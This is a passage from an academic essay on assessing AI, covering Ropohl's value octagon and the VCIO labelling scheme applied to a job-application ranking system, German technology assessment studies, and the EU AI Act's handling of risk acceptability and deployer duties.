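The octagon does not include accountability. Ropohl dealt with responsibility separately, and the guideline has a separate chapter on institutions, but an assessor who used only the eight values could finish the assessment without asking who handles complaints.

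The VCIO lists leave out economy and most of prosperity. They cover whether a system reliably does what its makers intended, but barely address whether it was worth making or who gains from it. This is reasonable for a label, since buyers can use an energy label to see which refrigerator uses less electricity and decide for themselves whether they need one. Technology assessment is broader and includes comparing a technology with its alternatives, such as doing without it.

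### A system that screens job applications

A large retailer might buy a system that ranks job applications and have its recruiters read only the top fifty. An assessor using the octagon might begin with economy, where the gain is obvious because the recruiters have less to read. Functionality is harder to judge, because the retailer can see how the people it hires perform but not how those it rejects would have done.

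Under prosperity, the assessor would ask what happens if other retailers buy the same system. An applicant whom the system ranks low may then be ranked low everywhere, whereas someone whom one recruiter dislikes can still apply to another shop. Under personality development, the assessor would ask about privacy and whether applicants will start tailoring their applications to the system. Societal quality covers justice, transparency and the chance to take part in working life. The most important finding is that the retailer's economy conflicts with the prosperity of the community, and that this conflict grows with every employer who adopts the product.

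A VCIO assessor would start with the vendor's records. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list seven indicators under the criterion of assuring fairness during development. The table shows an imaginary vendor's grades on four of them.

| Indicator | What the vendor has done | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a definition of fairness | Published and justified one, and checks it throughout the system's life, but wrote it without applicants | B |
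| Metrics for fairness | Uses several that match the definition, throughout the system's life | C |
| Analysis of the data for bias | Published a datasheet with its sources, methods and countermeasures | B |
| Trade-offs with other objectives | Identified and documented them without consulting applicants | E |

The scores are 1, 2, 1 and 4, and their mean is 2, a C. If the other three indicators also get a C, so does the criterion. The value of fairness has two further criteria, working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability. If the vendor gets a B for the first and an A for the second, the value scores (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, a B. The label then shows a B for fairness although the vendor's work against discrimination got only a C, partly because its servers run on renewable energy. Under the strictest form of the minimum rule, in which the weakest indicator sets the grade,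 the same evidence would give an E at best.

The four indicators record whether the vendor defines, measures and documents fairness, so neither grade shows how fair the rankings are. A vendor could measure a large gap between men and women, take modest steps to reduce it, publish everything and still get a good grade.

The 2020 report did include a result. Its best answer to the question about bias in the training data is that the developer ensures demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity. Demographic parity means that the system shortlists the same share of each group. Equality of odds means that it treats qualified applicants alike whatever their group, and unqualified applicants likewise. But these two demands usually conflict. Let t be the share of qualified applicants whom the system shortlists, f the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists, and p₁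 and p₂ the shares of qualified people in two groups. If t and f are the same for both groups, then

difference in shortlisting rates = (t − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose that half of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and that the system shortlists 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group. It then shortlists 45% of the first group and 31% of the second. The difference disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if the system shortlists qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, and so cannot tell them apart. When the groups differ, no useful system can get the best answer, and somebody has to choose between two ideas of equality. An assessor using the octagon would face the same choice under justice, with no more guidance.

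VCIO covers responsibility better. Its indicators for accountability include whether the vendor and the retailer have agreed in a contract who is responsible for what, whether there is an ombudsperson, and whether there is money to compensate people. Under the matrix, a system that employers use without the applicants' knowledge also belongs in class 3 for that reason alone, a point that a list of values could miss. The retailer could therefore use only rankings that people can understand.

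Martin and colleagues describe a case that requires care with both methods. A system filters out an applicant because of gender, but the applicant has already lost interest in the job. An assessor who counts only harmful consequences will find none, although the system has treated the applicant unjustly.

### Who does the weighing

The octagon's main weakness is that it has no rule for ranking the values. Two assessors can use it correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the retailer's system if one puts economy first and the other puts justice first. VDI devotes a subsection to the relationships among the values, but it fills only about a page in two languages. Lehrerfortbildung BW notes that the octagon also does not sort the values by kind. The guideline's definitions allow for a distinction between things people value as means and things they value for their own sake, yet the octagon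 lists profit and the survival of humanity together without marking the difference.

The lack of a moral justification is a weakness too, because the octagon describes the values a society holds, and a society can be wrong about what matters. A company could also work through all eight values, record every conflict and still carry out its original plan.

One can reply that engineers have no mandate to rank values for everyone else, and that an open list shows what is at stake while leaving the weighing to those entitled to decide. This is convincing when a parliament decides whether to permit a technology, since voters can remove its members. It is much less convincing for the retailer, which has an interest in the outcome and does not answer to the people it rejects. The reply would work there only if applicants or their representatives had a say in the decision.

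The AI Ethics Impact Group wants regulators to rank the values for each kind of use, for example in negotiation with everyone affected, while buyers may set stricter standards for themselves. It also offers two kinds of values as tie-breakers: option values, which concern how much freedom of action a decision leaves for later, and legacy values, which concern people's ability to keep judging their own decisions.

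These can help but can also conflict. To find out whether the system disadvantages women, the retailer needs to know the applicants' gender, but privacy counts against collecting it. Legacy values favour collection, because without the data nobody can judge the system's decisions. Option values may count against it, because nobody can take the data back after a leak.

A rating scheme would turn this dispute into one grade for privacy and another for fairness, and averaging could then hide it among unrelated indicators. The specification keeps the individual answers, so an expert can look them up, but most applicants and many buyers will see only the letters. Printing the weakest criterion beside each letter would take little space and show them what to ask about first.

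## Technology assessment studies of AI and the EU AI Act

Members of parliament have to weigh values such as privacy and fairness when they legislate on AI. In Germany, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has advised the federal parliament and its committees on technology since 1990. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe runs TAB, does its own research, and works with the Vienna institute ITA on reports for the Austrian Parliament.

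Parliament chooses TAB's topics. According to TAB, committees and parliamentary groups submit requests, a group of rapporteurs selects among them by consensus, and the research committee makes the final decision. The committees and parliamentary groups made about 50 proposals for 2026 and 2027. TAB reports that these led to twelve studies, on subjects including AI agents, AI in health care and "Law as Code", a new form of law-making.

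This procedure ensures that somebody in parliament wants each study, but a subject may have to wait until a politician notices it. TAB partly makes up for this by scanning for new developments itself. In its report on 2024 and 2025, TAB (2026) counts 18 short profiles from that work.

### What the studies found

Two of TAB's papers on AI are now mainly of historical interest. In one of them, *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* ("Possible Discrimination through Algorithmic Decision Systems and Machine Learning"), Kolleck and Orwat (2020) surveyed the debate on whether algorithms decide more or less fairly than people. They discuss options including a duty to label such systems and stricter evaluation as the stakes rise. Six months later, the European Commission proposed a law with both features.

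*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and Other Computer Models for Language Processing") (Albrecht, 2023) gave an overview of how ChatGPT works, what people might use it for and its possible consequences. It described a system that could write eloquently on a wide range of topics and produce whole essays or computer programs. The paper came out five months after ChatGPT's launch, and within a week a Bundestag committee held a public hearing based on it.

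One of TAB's newest AI studies examines how far public authorities can improve their staff planning by analysing employee data. TAB concludes that they can plan staffing and training more precisely, but that they need transparent criteria, early involvement of staff councils and strict ethical limits on the use of data. A vendor can help make the criteria transparent by documenting how the software reaches its results, but the other two conditions depend on the authority that buys it.

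ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) ("AI and the Labour Market"), a six-page briefing written with ITAS, also deals with work, examining how AI affects skills and people's first jobs. ITA warns that forecasts of these effects are uncertain, but sees a risk of deskilling, particularly in skilled service work. Ropohl describes the same process in his example of the firm that dismisses its bookkeepers.

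Deskilling is hard to detect by examining a machine, which is a problem for a proposal from ITAS and its partners. *KI-Systeme* ("AI Systems"), by Humm, Lingner, Jan C. Schmidt and Karsten Wendland, introduces a 2021 special issue of the technology assessment journal TATuP and argues that assessors should work close to the technical core of AI. It recommends studying research as well as finished applications, because designers still have many options at the research stage. However, the consequences are harder to foresee that early, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

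The introduction is an essay that uses examples from medicine, transport, finance and war, in which each opportunity brings a related risk. For example, if software that helps doctors read medical images works well for years, a new generation of doctors may come to trust it blindly and lose the ability to check it. This risk grows as the software improves, so high accuracy in a test would wrongly suggest that the risk is low. An assessor would have to return to the hospital years later and check how well the doctors can still read images without the software.

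Other contributions to the issue also cover more than the technical core. Bernd Beckert argues that companies rarely put guidelines on trustworthy AI into practice because they face pressure to reach the market quickly, uncertainty about which guidelines apply to which product, and the greater complexity of AI projects. Stefan Strauß traces many social risks to mismatches between how a system behaves and how people use it. Early assessment is still worthwhile, but assessors have to examine the system again after people have used it for some time.

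Technology assessments can become outdated quickly. In 2021 the editors described all existing AI as tailored to special tasks, which is no longer true now that there are general-purpose models.

None of these studies appears to depend on Ropohl. Humm and Lingner cite neither him nor VDI 3780, and TAB's account of its staff-data study mentions neither.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

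Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, all but one of whom work at ITAS, examined the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022; journal version 2024). Their method is conceptual. They ask what a regulator would have to decide before anyone could measure a risk to human dignity, privacy, justice or the common good.

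The draft sorted AI systems into four classes: forbidden, high-risk, subject only to transparency duties, and free of binding rules. High-risk systems could go on the market if their providers managed the risks. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

To manage a risk, a provider has to know how much of it is acceptable. Experiments can show the dose at which a toxic substance begins to cause harm. Research can also show what causes an algorithm to discriminate, but no experiment can show how much discrimination to tolerate. Even deciding which of two kinds of error to avoid more depends on values. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing a sick patient, while criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting an innocent person.

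Orwat and colleagues then identify who would make these choices. The Commission decides which uses count as high-risk. Private standards bodies write technical standards, and the law presumes that a provider who follows them has met the legal requirements. If a standard prescribes only procedures, such as keeping a risk register, the provider decides the rest, including what error rate is low enough. Most providers also certify their own systems.

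Orwat and colleagues object that providers should not decide whether an interference with a fundamental right is acceptable. A court asks whether the interference serves a public interest and whether a milder measure would do, while a company weighs it against its own profits. Standards bodies have no democratic mandate either, and people who cannot afford to attend their meetings have little influence. A single decision also affects everyone the system assesses.

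The final Act still has this problem. Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges. In practice, the provider usually will, because it runs the risk management.

Orwat and colleagues are more convincing about the problem than about the remedy. They want major value decisions to be made through inclusive democratic processes involving elected politicians and the people affected. But they do not say which decisions are major, and no parliament can set the error rate for every product. A workable division might have legislators choose the definition of fairness for recruitment, for example, and engineers choose the size of the test sample.

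Later work by Bareis, one of the team, is also in tension with this view. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025) compares official documents on civil and military AI from the United States, China, France and Germany. He finds governments regulating AI while promoting it with grand promises. He argues that technology assessment developed close to parliaments and has given too little attention to states that pursue their own advantage. If he is right, moving decisions from companies to governments does not by itself ensure that disinterested parties make them.

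reframe[Tech] (2022), a project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposes a more modest reform, in which politicians and standards bodies would give civil society groups the money and standing to help write standards as equals. This would bring in people who have reason to ask about the error rate, though it would not give the standards bodies a democratic mandate.

### What became of the word "socio-technical"

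The Act's ethical vocabulary comes largely from an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018. The group wrote in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that trust must extend beyond the AI system to all the people and processes in its "socio-technical context", throughout the system's life. On this view, a reliable program in a careless organisation would not count as trustworthy AI.

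The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that uses certain techniques and produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines it as a "machine-based system" that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". Neither definition contains the word "socio-technical" or includes the people who use the system. The word is also missing from the final Act's articles on human oversight, deployers and the assessment of fundamental rights. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble lists the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines, but without the phrase about context.

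The change in the definition is relevant to Ropohl's exception for goal-setting. In the draft, as in Ropohl's theory, people set the goals. The final wording also covers a system that acquired an objective in training that nobody wrote down. Otherwise, a provider could have argued that a system whose goals people had not set was not an AI system under the Act.

The absence of the word "socio-technical" proves little, since a law can regulate how people use a machine without using the term. In the German Standardization Roadmap of 2022, DIN and DKE examined the draft's substance. They acknowledged that its aims were socio-technical, since AI was meant to be a tool for people and to serve their well-being. But they judged that its rules "relate more to the AI product" than to its use in work processes, and so only partly met the requirements of a socio-technical view.

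DIN and DKE concluded that nobody can ensure human oversight by examining the technology alone, because the person who oversees it is part of the system. Their benchmark for a view that includes both is the joint design of people, technology and organisation, as in the Tavistock studies.

### How far the final Act regulates use

The draft already required organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Negotiators added considerably more rules for them after the Roadmap came out. The table shows the three parts of the final Act that matter most here.

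| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it |
| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | Every organisation that uses a high-risk system | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system; inform employees before using it on them; tell people when it helps to decide about them |
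| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain |

The Act also forbids some uses of AI, whatever the quality of the product. Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Roadmap's judgement is therefore too harsh for the final text. Article 26 in particular deals with the organisation, because an overseer without authority cannot stop a system, even one with a well-designed stop button.

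The judgement still holds in part for the retailer that buys a system to rank job applications. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the vendor must manage risks, check its data for bias and make human oversight possible. The retailer must appoint competent overseers and tell applicants about the system. But a private retailer does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although a city council that bought the same product would.

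The retailer's recruiters read only the top fifty applications, so the ranking is final for everyone else unless an overseer looks further down the list. This cutoff affects applicants as much as most of the product's technical features do, and the vendor may never learn of it. The retailer's managers must monitor the system, but no article of the Act requires them to justify the cutoff or ask whether recruiters have time to read more. No one has to examine what would happen if every large retailer in the region bought the same system, because even the Article 27 assessment covers only one deployer's use.

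These duties do not apply yet. Grass sets out the original timetable in *Status Update*. Under it, the Act would have applied in general from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery or medical devices on 2 August 2028. The delay covers deployers' duties as well as providers', so nobody can yet say how well Article 26 works in practice.

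### Regulating the product or its use

Starting with the product makes sense because one vendor may supply a thousand employers, and an authority can examine one set of training data far more easily than a thousand personnel departments. The authority can demand the documents, test the system and order the vendor to withdraw it everywhere.

The Roadmap describes a case that suits this approach. In 2014, Amazon developed a program to sort job applications and trained it on applicants the company had accepted over ten years. Most of them were men, so the program learnt to prefer men. The fault was present before any recruiter used the program, and checking the data could have revealed it.

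Orwat and colleagues criticise the Act, but they also give another argument for early checks. Laws against discrimination mostly rely on victims to complain. A rejected applicant does not see how the system treated other applicants and seldom learns which criteria counted, so she may never suspect that she has a case. Somebody must therefore check the system for discrimination before it is used, and the vendor has the best access to the system.

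Product rules also make companies' obligations clearer. *AI standardisation*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the presumption of conformity "creates above all legal certainty for manufacturers". A duty to use AI responsibly offers no such certainty until courts have explained what it means. But the advantage of product rules depends on standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023 and whose lateness helped to delay the law. A product rule is easy to check only after somebody has decided what to check for, and that decision is the same choice of values that Orwat and colleagues describe.

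German law on machinery suggests that a legislator can regulate both the design of a technology and its use. DIN and DKE explain that manufacturers are responsible for the design of a machine and employers for safety at the workplace, under separate laws. For example, the maker of a metal press has to fit a guard, and the factory's operator has to make sure that nobody removes it to work faster. They also stress that standards cannot settle everything at work, because the German constitution leaves working conditions largely to employers and unions, and many details are better negotiated within each company. On this reading, a product law with gaps on how products are used is acceptable if labour law and works councils fill those gaps.

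The comparison with machinery is limited, however, because an inspector can see that a guard is missing but not whether a recruiter has thought about a ranking or merely clicked on it. The automatically generated logs, which Article 26 obliges deployers to keep for at least six months, might help if they also showed how often recruiters departed from the ranking and how long they spent on each application. A recruiter who has accepted ten thousand rankings in a row, at three seconds each, is probably not overseeing the system. But keeping such logs would also mean monitoring the recruiters, so the staff council would have to agree on who may read them.

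### Where the framing comes from

Nobody in this debate appears to base an argument on Ropohl's work. The Roadmap's chapter on socio-technical systems draws on Emery and Trist, Albert Cherns's work on the joint design of work and technology, the work psychologist Eberhard Ulich, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. For systems theory, it cites Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Niklas Luhmann, among others. Bareis takes the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" from Sheila Jasanoff's work in science and technology studies, where it means shared visions of a future that technology makes possible. Orwat and colleagues rely on law, research on risk, and science and technology studies.

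The nearest connection is a textbook on socio-informatics that the Roadmap's chapter cites. Tobias Krafft, who wrote the thesis on Uber, co-wrote the textbook.
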